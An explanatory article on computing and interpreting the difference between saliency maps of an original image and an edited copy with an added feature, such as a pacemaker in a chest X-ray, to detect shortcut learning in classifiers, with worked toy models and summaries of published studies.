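# Comparing saliency maps before and after adding a feature to a model's input

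## What is a saliency map, and why compare two of them?

Suppose a researcher edits a pacemaker into the chest X-ray of a patient who has none, and a classifier that estimates whether the heart is enlarged scores the edited image higher than the original. The researcher wants to know whether the higher score depends on the pacemaker instead of the heart.

A saliency map is one tool for such a question. It gives each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, a number for how much that part matters to one chosen output of a model. Software displays the numbers as a heat map over the image. Another common name for a saliency map is "attribution map." To study the pacemaker, the researcher computes one map for the original X-ray and one for the edited X-ray, and subtracts the first from the second.

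### Scores, shortcuts and edited pairs

A classifier produces a logit for each class, which is a raw number that can take any value. The logits are then converted to probabilities between 0 and 1. If the classes are mutually exclusive, this is usually done with the softmax, which divides the exponential of each class's logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. A chest X-ray model that checks for several diseases usually converts each logit $S$ separately, as $p = 1/(1+e^{-S})$.

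A saliency map can explain either the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the map. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so a gradient map of the probability is about 25 times fainter at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$, even if the logit depends on the pixels in exactly the same way. With a softmax, an optimiser can also raise one class's probability just by lowering the scores of the others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) found this when they generated images to maximise a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, so they used the logit instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, also uses the logit. Below, $S(x)$ means the logit of the chosen class for input $x$.

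The worry behind the pacemaker example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is supposed to judge by. People with pacemakers tend to have heart disease, so a model could do well on "enlarged heart" partly by detecting the device. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-ray models, list medical devices among the known sources of shortcuts, along with the markers that show which side of the patient is the left, and with age and sex. Devices, they note, are often easier to identify than the disease and can affect predictions more. (Their own edits added diseases to X-rays without findings, not devices.)

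Ordinary test scores can hide a shortcut that a model has learned. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (December 2022) compares two classifiers of cats and dogs, one of which was trained on data where every cat photo had a watermark. The two performed similarly on test images with the same watermarks. On images without watermarks, the classifier trained on the watermarked data labelled almost everything a dog.

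An edited pair consists of an original input $x$ and a copy $x^{+}$ to which someone has added one feature. Two quantities come out of it. If $M_i(x)$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, then

$$\text{output change} = S(x^{+}) - S(x), \qquad \text{difference map}_i = M_i(x^{+}) - M_i(x).$$

The output change is a single number, while the difference map has one number per pixel. That number is positive where saliency went up after the edit and negative where it went down.

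A saliency map may not match what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness is the degree to which it does. A plausible map is easy to mistake for a faithful one. Yang and Kim (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that an object's edges can look appealing in a map and have nothing to do with the prediction.

### How the common methods compute a map

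Simonyan and colleagues started from linear models. If a classifier computes $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the weight $w_i$ is exactly how much the score rises per unit of brightness in pixel $i$. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but very close to any one image it behaves approximately like a linear model, and the weights of that local model are the derivatives of the score. Hence the plain gradient map:

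$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A saliency map shows how far the model's score would move if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, so the method takes little compute. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three colour channels' absolute values at each pixel. Other researchers keep the derivative's sign, so that the map also shows the direction of the effect.

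However, an input can contribute to the output even where the output is not sensitive to small changes in it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though $x$ caused the entire change. The same thing can happen with a large, obvious pacemaker if it moves the score onto a plateau where small changes to its pixels no longer matter.

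Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$M_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is a linear estimate of how much the score changes because the pixel has its present value instead of zero. For a linear model, the estimates are exact and add up to the difference between the image's score and the score of an all-zero image. For a deep network, these estimates generally don't add up to that difference. The plateau problem remains (in the example above, 2 times 0 is still 0), and a pixel whose value is zero gets zero saliency however much the model depends on it.

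Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with plateaus. The method needs a reference input $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal; for images they suggest a black one. The computation fades the reference gradually into the actual image, takes the gradient at each step along the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from its reference value:

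$$M_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

It measures how much of the score's change between reference and image is due to changes in pixel $i$ along that path. In the one-variable example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the saliency is 1, the full change in the output.

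That match is no accident. Integrated Gradients has the property of completeness:

$$\sum_i M_i(x) = S(x) - S(x')$$

Completeness lets each score be read in the same units as the logit, so a pixel with a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the change in the logit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says this property gives meaning to the scores' magnitude and sign. Scores in a plain gradient map can't be read this way. Integrated gradients takes some computing time (Sundararajan and colleagues put it at 20 to 300 calls to the network), and its scores depend on the reference. A pixel that equals its reference value always scores zero, so with a black reference the dark, air-filled parts of a lung will tend to score low. Sarpong and Commey list the alternatives in use, including the average image, random training images and a blurred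 copy of the input, and each one changes what the scores are measured against.

Two variants of the plain gradient are common in experiments. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps, which removes much of the speckle. Sarpong and Commey define it with absolute values and Yang and Kim with signed ones, and the two versions can differ a lot because positive and negative gradients cancel only in the signed version. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Modern networks contain many units (ReLUs) that let positive values through and block negative ones, and guided backpropagation also discards negative signals on the way back. The resulting maps are crisp, but they no longer show the derivative of the model's score, and they have done poorly in later tests.

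Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid than the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of channels, each a small grid of numbers $A^k_{uv}$ that are large wherever the channel's pattern occurs in the image. The method first gives every channel a weight, the average over all $Z$ grid positions of the score's gradient with respect to that channel. It then adds up the channels using those weights, and finally sets negative totals to zero:

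$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The result shows where the patterns that raise the score are present, and software stretches it to the size of the image. Evidence against the class disappears in the last step. Fine detail is also lost, because common networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The metal case of a pacemaker might fill a cell or two, but its wire leads are too thin to fill any.

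Occlusion does without gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image to see which ones the classifier's output depended on. For a patch $p$,

$$M_p(x) = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

which measures how much the score falls when the patch goes missing. This is about as direct as a map can get, but it tests one patch at a time. In Google PAIR's demonstration, covering the bottom left corner changed the watermark classifier's prediction, as it should. With a finer grid the corner stopped standing out, because covering one small box does not show what would happen if several boxes went missing together.

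Shapley values, which come from game theory, address exactly this. Start from a reference input, restore the parts of the real image one by one in some order, and note how much the score moves when part $i$ goes in. Then average over all possible orders:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ S(\text{earlier parts and } i) - S(\text{earlier parts}) \big]$$

A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added to those already in place, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. Suppose a score equals the larger of two cues, the heart's outline and the pacemaker, both present at strength 1. Covering either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both of them zero. Shapley values give each of them ½, because whichever is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half the orders. SHAP, a widely used family of methods,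 estimates these values because there are too many orders to compute them exactly. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts and 10,000 factorial orders, so people sample orders and group pixels into regions.

Shapley values are also complete, but two complete methods can divide the same total differently. For example, a score might equal the smaller of two inputs, with both references at 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole change, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

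### Why one map is hard to read alone

A typical saliency map highlights many parts of an image. For the cat and dog classifier that had not learned the watermark, Google PAIR found that the maps highlighted eyes, noses and body shape, all possibly relevant but hard to interpret. The usual display settings make maps even harder to interpret. Yang and Kim, following earlier practice, cap the most extreme values and rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. Practically any map then has a bright spot somewhere, even if the score hardly depends on any pixel.

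A viewer who sees only the edited X-ray's map has nothing to compare the bright spot with. A pacemaker's leads run down into the heart, so a bright area there fits a model that relies on the leads equally as well as one that correctly relies on the heart's outline. A bright patch over the metal case might mean that the model relies on the device, or only that the saliency method highlights sharp edges. The map of the original X-ray provides a comparison with the same patient, heart and exposure, but without the device. If the area over the heart was just as bright in that map, the leads aren't needed to explain the brightness.

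Comparing two maps only helps with features that have their own location in the input. One of Google PAIR's classifiers judged animals by their colour, but its maps highlighted the face and body, as one would hope to see from a sound model. A map shows locations but not which property of the pixels there the model uses, and subtracting a second map doesn't add that information.

### Whether the feature matters, and where the evidence lies

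Finding out whether adding the pacemaker changes the classifier's score doesn't require a saliency map. You can run the images with and without the pacemaker through the model and compare the outputs, ideally for a few hundred patients. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect. A causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature, whereas most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute an association relative to some reference. Adding the pacemaker is an intervention on the input, so the change in output is its causal effect, provided the edit changed nothing else.

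The other question is where in the input the model's evidence lies, and the change in output is not enough to answer it. A higher score for "enlarged heart" could come from the device. It could also come from the heart, if the leads now cross its outline and alter how the network processes that region. Or the editing tool may have enlarged the heart by accident, in which case the higher score is correct and there is no shortcut. Radiologists who checked the images in Cooke and colleagues' study often found enlarged hearts in X-rays to which the tool was supposed to add some other disease. The output change can be the same in all three cases, but a faithful map could help to tell them apart, because new saliency would appear over the device in the first case and over the heart in the other two.

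Cooke and colleagues first measured how predictions changed across edited pairs. Separately, they compared saliency maps from before and after the edit to check whether the added disease was responsible, and called the result a "change in focus". The phrase is natural but a little misleading, because it suggests that a classifier looks at things, when the quantity is a difference between two sets of saliency scores.

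A saliency map also doesn't show how the output changed. In a plain gradient map, more saliency over the pacemaker means that the score has become more sensitive to those pixels, but the score itself may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. If the map uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the sensitivity either, so a model that had learned to treat a pacemaker as evidence against an enlarged heart could produce the same bright patch.

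## How is the difference between two maps calculated, and what does it measure?

Computing a difference map takes six steps:

1. Choose one output of the model to explain, such as the logit for "enlarged heart."
2. Compute a saliency map for the original input and another for the edited copy, with the same method and settings.
3. Keep the signs of the scores, or take absolute values.
4. Leave the scores as they are, or rescale them.
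5. Subtract the original's map from the edited copy's map, pixel by pixel.
6. View the result as an image, or average it over a marked region such as the outline of the added pacemaker.

The subtraction itself is trivial. The choices around it can determine whether the pacemaker seems to gain saliency, lose it or stay the same.

### Which output, and which settings

Saliency code often explains whichever class the model predicts. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, explains the logit of the predicted class. This causes no problem there, because the paper only considers perturbations that don't change the prediction. But an added feature may well change it. If a watermark changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the code subtracts a map for "cat" from a map for "dog", and the result mixes the effect of the watermark with the ordinary difference between the two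 classes. The researcher should therefore choose the class in advance and use it for both maps.

NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a worked example in code, compares maps of clean and degraded photos. It computes every map for the correct class, even when the model predicts a different one. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) subtract the maps of two models on one input instead of one model on two inputs, but they also hold the class and the reference input fixed.

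The other settings should also be the same for both maps. For Integrated Gradients these are the reference input and the number of steps, for occlusion the patch size and fill colour, and for Grad-CAM the layer. Methods that use random numbers should use the same ones for both maps. If SmoothGrad draws new noise for the edited image, part of the difference map comes from the change in noise. The same problem arises if SHAP samples different feature orders for the two maps.

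### Three toy models

Suppose a model has only two inputs. Input $a$ is 1 if the heart's outline looks enlarged, input $b$ is 1 if there is a pacemaker, and each is 0 otherwise. The original is $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and the edited copy is $(1, 1)$.

Start with a linear model, $f = 2a + 3b$. The original scores 2 and the edited copy scores 5, so the output change is 3. The gradient map is $(2, 3)$ for both inputs, because a linear model has the same weights everywhere, and so the difference map is $(0, 0)$. Neither map contains a mistake. A gradient measures sensitivity, and this model was just as sensitive to a pacemaker before anyone added one. Gradient times input behaves differently:

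$$(2 \cdot 1,\; 3 \cdot 0) = (2, 0) \quad \longrightarrow \quad (2 \cdot 1,\; 3 \cdot 1) = (2, 3)$$

The difference is $(0, 3)$, which places the whole output change on the feature that changed.

For the same model, the difference between the maps changes again if they explain the probability instead of the logit. The sigmoid is much flatter at a logit of 5 than at 2, so the gradient map of the probability goes from $(0.21, 0.31)$ to $(0.013, 0.020)$. Saliency over the pacemaker falls by 94%, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model relies less on the pacemaker, because adding it raised the probability from 0.88 to 0.99.

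Now suppose that either sign of disease is enough for the full score: $f = \min(1, a + b)$. Both inputs score 1, so the output change is zero. Take Integrated Gradients with a reference of $(0, 0)$. For the original, the path raises only $a$, and the score rises with it from 0 to 1, so the map is $(1, 0)$. For the edited copy, the path raises $a$ and $b$ together. The score reaches its ceiling halfway, when both equal 0.5. Up to that point each gradient is 1, and from there on it is 0. Each average gradient is therefore 0.5 and the map is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The difference is

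$$(0.5, 0.5) - (1, 0) = (-0.5, +0.5)$$

Adding the pacemaker did not change the score, but on a heat map, saliency would appear to move from the heart to the pacemaker. A viewer might conclude that the pacemaker had replaced the heart as the main influence on the score.

I don't think the usual axioms rule this out. The Dummy axiom in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* requires zero attribution for any input that has no effect on the function. The pacemaker does affect this function at other inputs, because if the heart looks normal, the device alone raises the score from 0 to 1. So the 0.5 reflects the model's real use of the device as a substitute for an abnormal-looking heart, which the output change for this patient doesn't show.

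 The difference map alone doesn't show whether a viewer is looking at a substitute of this kind or at an effect that occurred.

In the third model, the pacemaker counts only if the heart also looks enlarged, so $f = ab$. Adding the pacemaker raises the score from 0 to 1. The original's Integrated Gradients map is $(0, 0)$ because the score stays at 0 along the whole path. For the edited copy, both features rise together, and each gradient equals $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. The average gradient is 0.5, so the map and the difference are both $(0.5, 0.5)$. The difference assigns half of the output change to the heart, although the edit only added the pacemaker.

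The plain gradient does worse here. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$, so the map goes from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The difference, $(1, 0)$, is entirely on the heart. Gradient times input goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and that difference sums to twice the output change.

These maps are right in one sense, because the heart affects the score only when the pacemaker is present. But they would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the device raised the score. Adding the device was the only change, yet one method attributes half of the increase to it and another attributes none.

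### The total is fixed, the placement is not

For the three toy models, the Integrated Gradients differences add up to 3, 0 and 1, which are exactly the output changes. This follows from completeness. If both maps use the same reference input $x'$, its score cancels:

$$\sum_i \big[ M_i(x^{+}) - M_i(x) \big] = \big[ S(x^{+}) - S(x') \big] - \big[ S(x) - S(x') \big] = S(x^{+}) - S(x)$$

Shapley values and DeepLIFT also satisfy completeness. DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), passes differences from a reference back through the network instead of gradients, so it still works where the gradient is zero. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) calls DeepLIFT's version of completeness "summation-to-delta".

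The reference scores don't cancel if each image has its own reference. For example, if the reference is a blurred copy of the input, the blurred edited X-ray still contains a pale smudge where the pacemaker was, and the model may respond to the smudge. The sum of the difference map is then the output change minus the difference between the two reference scores.

Checking the sum takes little computation and can detect mismatched references or too few integration steps, but not misplaced saliency. For $\min(1, a + b)$, the differences $(0, 0)$, $(-0.5, +0.5)$ and $(-7, +7)$ would all pass because each sums to zero.

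Occlusion has no such guarantee. In the same model, its map goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$, because each feature in the edited copy makes up for the loss of the other. The changes add up to $-1$, even though the output stayed the same. Hemmat and Fatemi, who use occlusion, measure this gap and treat a large one as a warning that adding up single-feature effects may be unreliable.

### Signed or absolute scores

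If a pixel's score goes from $-0.4$ to $+0.4$, the signed difference is $+0.8$ and the difference of absolute values is zero. If it goes from $-0.5$ to $-0.1$, the signed difference is $+0.4$ and the difference of absolute values is $-0.4$. In this second example, a heat map of signed differences shows a gain because the pixel now counts less against the class, while a heat map of differences of absolute values shows a loss because the pixel counts less overall.

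Some researchers subtract the maps and then take the absolute value. This shows where saliency changed and how much, but not whether it went up or down. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores, because their benchmark tests for features that wrongly appear important. A change from $-3$ to $-1$ then disappears, since both scores are dropped. Taking absolute values or keeping only positive scores also breaks completeness, so the difference map no longer has to sum to the change in the model's output.

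Signed maps also need care, because a positive score means different things in different methods. In a gradient map, it means that brightening the pixel would raise the model's output. In Integrated Gradients, it means that moving the pixel from its reference value to its present value raised the output. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the input $(1, -1)$, with a reference of $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients gives scores of $(1, 1)$, which add up to the output of 2. These scores seem to suggest that raising both inputs would raise the output, but raising both by the same amount has no effect. The second input's score is positive because the input is below its reference. A dark pixel in an X-ray can likewise get a positive score because it is darker than a grey reference.

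### What rescaling does

Take a model with $f = 2a + 8b$ and use gradient times input. The raw map goes from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 8)$. The heart's score is 2 both times, and the true difference is $(0, 8)$. Now divide each map by its own maximum, as display code often does:

$$(2, 0) / 2 = (1, 0), \qquad (2, 8) / 8 = (0.25, 1), \qquad \text{difference} = (-0.75, +1)$$

The heart's role in the model hasn't changed, but it seems to lose three quarters of its saliency because the pacemaker's large score stretched the scale. This error is awkward for shortcut research because someone who suspects a shortcut expects to see saliency move from the heart to the device. If the researcher divides both maps by the same number, here 8, the result is $(0, 1)$ and the apparent loss disappears.

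Rescaling each map separately can be reasonable because gradients can be much larger for one image than for another, and a researcher may care about each region's share of the total. In the example, the heart's share fell from 100% to 20%, but this does not show that the model relies less on the heart.

Capping extreme values can also hide a change in saliency. Yang and Kim cap each map at its 99th percentile before rescaling it. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 of the 50,176 pixels lie above the cap. A watermark of 20 by 20 pixels has only 400, so all of it could lie above the cap in both maps, and its saliency could then rise tenfold without any visible change. Calculating one cap from both maps together partly avoids this, but it's safer to subtract the raw scores and cap only for display.

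The NRTK notebook displays signed maps on a fixed colour scale from $-1$ to $1$, so that the same colour means the same score in every picture. It also summarises the difference between two maps with single numbers, such as their correlation. For a photo of a ship, the correlation between the original map and the map of a slightly degraded photo was 0.44, and it fell to 0.22 with stronger degradation. For a cat, the correlations ran from 0.03 to $-0.12$. There were only two photos, and the edits blurred the whole image rather than adding a feature, but the results show how much a map can change when an object stays in the same place. According to the notebook, another of its measures, the sum of squared differences, gives little insight into what caused the change. Correlation is also limited because it ignores the overall size of the scores, so if every score in a map doubles, the correlation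 with the old map is still 1.

### Grad-CAM differences

Grad-CAM usually takes its channels from the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* describes as the conventional compromise between meaning and spatial detail. This choice makes a single map blurry and has other drawbacks for a difference map.

The maps are calculated on a coarse grid, so their difference can't separate a change over a pacemaker lead from a change over the heart muscle it crosses. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image smooths the change into neighbouring cells. A cell in a late layer also responds to a much wider area than its own square, so a device near the shoulder can alter cells some distance away.

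Another cost comes from the channel weights. Each weight is an average over the whole grid, and Grad-CAM computes it afresh for the edited image. Before negative totals go to zero, the change in one channel's contribution to a cell is

$$\alpha_k^{+} A_{uv}^{k+} - \alpha_k A_{uv}^{k} = \alpha_k \big( A_{uv}^{k+} - A_{uv}^{k} \big) + \big( \alpha_k^{+} - \alpha_k \big) A_{uv}^{k+}$$

where the plus sign marks values from the edited image. The first term is the change in how strongly the pattern is present in that cell. The second is the change in the weight, and it affects every cell where the pattern occurs. Say that a cell over the heart has an activation of 2 in both images, while the channel's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.3 because of the pacemaker. The cell's score drops from 1.0 to 0.6 without any change in the cell.

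Setting negative totals to zero hides some changes and shrinks others. A cell that goes from $-3$ to $-1$ shows no difference, and one that goes from $-3$ to $+1$ shows a rise of 1 instead of 4. If the software then rescales each map to its own maximum, the difference also includes the false loss from the rescaling example. A cell over the heart can therefore darken for three reasons other than the model relying less on the heart.

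### Reducing the difference to a region score

Judging a difference map by eye is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking, so researchers often average the saliency inside a marked region $C$. Yang and Kim's definition amounts to

$$R_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} M_i(x), \qquad \text{change} = R_C(x^{+}) - R_C(x)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of pixels in the region. They use the same region for both images, even though the original has nothing there but background. That is the right comparison, because it removes whatever saliency the spot had before the edit.

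The average change in saliency depends on how tightly someone outlines the region. If a device of 400 pixels gains 0.8 logits of saliency in total, its average gain is 0.002 per pixel. With a loose outline of 1,600 pixels and no change in the extra area, the average gain is 0.0005. The sum is 0.8 in both cases, and with a complete method it is in the same units as the output change. Yang and Kim also divide the size of the change by the region's original score, and they count any result above 10% as visible. This ratio is unstable when the original score is near zero, as it may be over an empty corner of an X-ray.

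A region score for the pacemaker leaves out the rest of the image. In the model $f = ab$, it would include the gain of 0.5 on the pacemaker but not the other 0.5 on the heart. A second score for everything outside the outline can be calculated from the same maps.

### One map from the original to the edited copy

There is a way to avoid subtracting maps altogether. Integrated Gradients already explains the difference between two inputs, so the researcher can use the original as the reference and the edited copy as the target:

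$$D_i = (x_i^{+} - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big( x + \alpha (x^{+} - x) \big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Along the path, the pacemaker fades into the patient's own X-ray, instead of the whole X-ray fading in from black. The pixel scores add up to the change in the model's output, and pixels that the edit didn't change score exactly zero.

For $\min(1, a + b)$, the path runs from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The score stays at its maximum of 1 along the whole path, so the gradient is zero and the map is $(0, 0)$. For $ab$, the gradient with respect to $b$ equals $a$, which is 1 throughout the path, so the map is $(0, 1)$.

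| Model | Output change | Difference of two maps | One map, original to edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a + 3b$ | 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| $\min(1, a + b)$ | 0 | (−0.5, +0.5) | (0, 0) |
| $ab$ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Most people who ask what adding the pacemaker did would want these answers, but the answers leave out information that the subtraction captured, though clumsily. The $(0, 0)$ doesn't show that the pacemaker could substitute for an enlarged heart in the model's prediction, and the $(0, 1)$ doesn't show that the pacemaker affects the prediction only because the heart already looks enlarged.

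A single map from the original to the edited copy can assign saliency only to pixels that the edit changed, which limits how well it can distinguish between possible reasons for a higher score. If the editing tool accidentally enlarged the heart, those pixels changed too, and the map can show that they contributed. But if the leads alter how the network processes an otherwise unchanged heart, the map attributes the whole effect to the leads. The map is useful when the edit covers many pixels and the researcher wants to know which of them mattered. If the edit changes only one number, the map gives no information beyond the change in output.

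Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, apply the same mathematics to changes in banks' forecasts of credit losses from one run to the next. They point out that the inputs along the straight path must be meaningful, and that this condition fails when, for example, the two runs contain different loans. The image path also fails this condition, because its midpoint shows a half-transparent pacemaker, which does not appear in real X-rays. A different path from the original to the edited copy can also divide the change differently.

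A researcher can avoid half-transparent devices by using Shapley values, which are calculated by switching whole parts of the edit on and off. If the edit has two parts, the metal case and the leads, the researcher needs four images: the original, one with only the case, one with only the leads, and one with both. Mei and Lin warn against adding the parts in a single order. If the score rises only when both are present, the part added last gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each part half the credit. The number of images doubles with each additional part, so this works for a handful of parts but not for pixels.

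### Tests of the single-map approach

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021). They trained generators to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another, called a counterfactual, and kept a pair only if the classifier gave the new class a probability of at least 0.8. They used several saliency methods to compare the two images. For Grad-CAM, they first subtracted the two images' channel activations, then weighted the result with gradients from the counterfactual alone, so the weights could not differ between the images. They also took absolute values instead of setting negatives to zero.

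To score a map, they copied its highlighted area from the real image into the counterfactual and measured how far the real class's probability recovered. They repeated this with areas of increasing size. A score near 1 means a small area was enough for the probability to recover. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, and two synthetic sets of shapes. In one synthetic set, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in the other, on which of three shapes is missing.

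| Dataset | Integrated Gradients, paired | Integrated Gradients, one image | Grad-CAM, paired | Grad-CAM, one image | Pixel difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Triangle count | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Missing shape | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

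The paired version of each method scored higher than the one-image version on every dataset. Part of this advantage is built into the scoring, because copying pixels that are identical in both images can't change anything, and only the one-image maps include such pixels. The "pixel difference" column uses no saliency method and just marks where the two images differ, yet it did as well as paired Integrated Gradients on three of the four datasets. The synapse dataset is better evidence for the paired methods, because knowing what the classifier responds to helped there beyond knowing what changed. Eckstein and colleagues didn't compare their maps with the difference of two finished maps, so the table doesn't show which is better.

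Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, generated healthy versions of medical images that showed disease and used them as references for Integrated Gradients. They measured how much of the saliency fell outside the area experts had marked as diseased. Compared with an all-zero reference, the best healthy reference lowered this share from 85% to 72% for pressure recordings of the oesophagus, from 92% to 85% for chest X-rays, and from 65% to 60% for brain scans.

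Those marks show where the disease is, which may not be where the evidence the classifier uses is. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful map of it would do badly on this test. Geiger and colleagues had a similar problem when they deleted all saliency outside the marks and then replaced the remaining pixels in order of importance. The classifier's confidence fell more slowly than it should have if those pixels held the evidence. They could not tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the image or reacting to the damage from the replacement.

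*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) assigns scores to descriptors of the image instead of pixels, and demonstrates the method on digits and photos of celebrities' faces. This could help with features that have no location, such as colour, but it requires a second dataset to supply the descriptors.

The plain pixel difference did very well on Eckstein and colleagues' digits and shapes but poorly on Geiger and colleagues' medical images, where between 87% and 97% of it fell outside the experts' marks. The generators in the medical study had altered pixels all over the image as well as in the diseased area.

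## How can a feature be added without changing anything else?

A difference map shows the effect of a pacemaker only if the original and the edited copy are identical apart from the pacemaker. Pasting pixels in by hand comes closest to this, but the result can look artificial. Generative models make more natural images, but they also make unintended changes.

### Pasting a symbol

The most controlled edit overwrites a small block of pixels with a symbol such as a watermark and leaves all other pixels unchanged. The symbol may still hide something the model was using, and its edges may be sharper than anything in a real X-ray.

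Experimenters can also easily add symbols to training images to create a planted shortcut, which they then know the model relies on. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) assigned a different symbol to each of five findings in chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart. About 81% of the training images had the symbols for the patient's findings, 9% had the symbols for the findings the patient didn't have, and 10% had no symbols.

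The test set was 234 X-rays that three radiologists had labelled. In the "shortcut" version of the test, a finding's symbol appeared on the X-rays of every patient with that finding, and in the "adversarial" version it appeared on those of every patient without it.

Palepu and Beam compared networks that learned from the labels alone with networks that first learned to match X-rays to the text of their radiology reports. Each type had one version trained with symbols and one trained without, and all of them then had some further training on X-rays without symbols. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

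| Network | Trained with symbols? | Original X-rays | Shortcut test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | No | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Labels alone | Yes | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports first | No | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Reports first | Yes | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

With an AUC of 0.012, the label-trained network ranked almost every pair of patients in the wrong order. A network that had never seen the symbols scored about the same with and without them (top row of the table), so pasting them in did too little damage by itself to explain this result.

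Palepu and Beam also computed Integrated Gradients maps for each X-ray with and without symbols, and measured the cosine similarity between the two maps. The maps changed drastically for the label-trained network that had learned the symbols, but stayed much the same for the report-trained one. This score doesn't show where saliency went, so the evidence that it went to the symbols comes from looking at example maps.

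### Copying a real object

Pacemakers vary much more than symbols do, so for a realistic test, a researcher can cut a real device out of one X-ray along its outline and paste it into another. The rest of the image stays the same, but the device keeps the exposure and blur of its source image, and perhaps a thin rim of the old background.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, resized animals in photos and compared two ways of putting them back. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics. Plain pasting scored 50.64, and blending the animal in with a generative model scored 32.59. But blending can change the background, so they limited how far the model could alter the image.

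Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, copied objects between images to test for a shortcut that had arisen by accident. In their data from a public archive of skin photos, 46% of the benign images contained a coloured patch for calibrating colours, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers trained a standard classifier on these photos, then cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded the images where a patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

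The predicted probability of malignancy changed by 0.462 on average, and it fell in 98.9% of the images. It crossed the decision threshold of 0.4 in 69.5% of the images. The share of cancers that the classifier detected dropped from 88.6% to 19.1%.

### Filling in a region

A researcher can also start with an image that has the feature and remove it. An inpainting network fills the marked region with plausible background, and the pixels outside the region can stay unchanged. Besides the feature, the two images may also differ in the texture of the fill and in any other real detail that the region contained.

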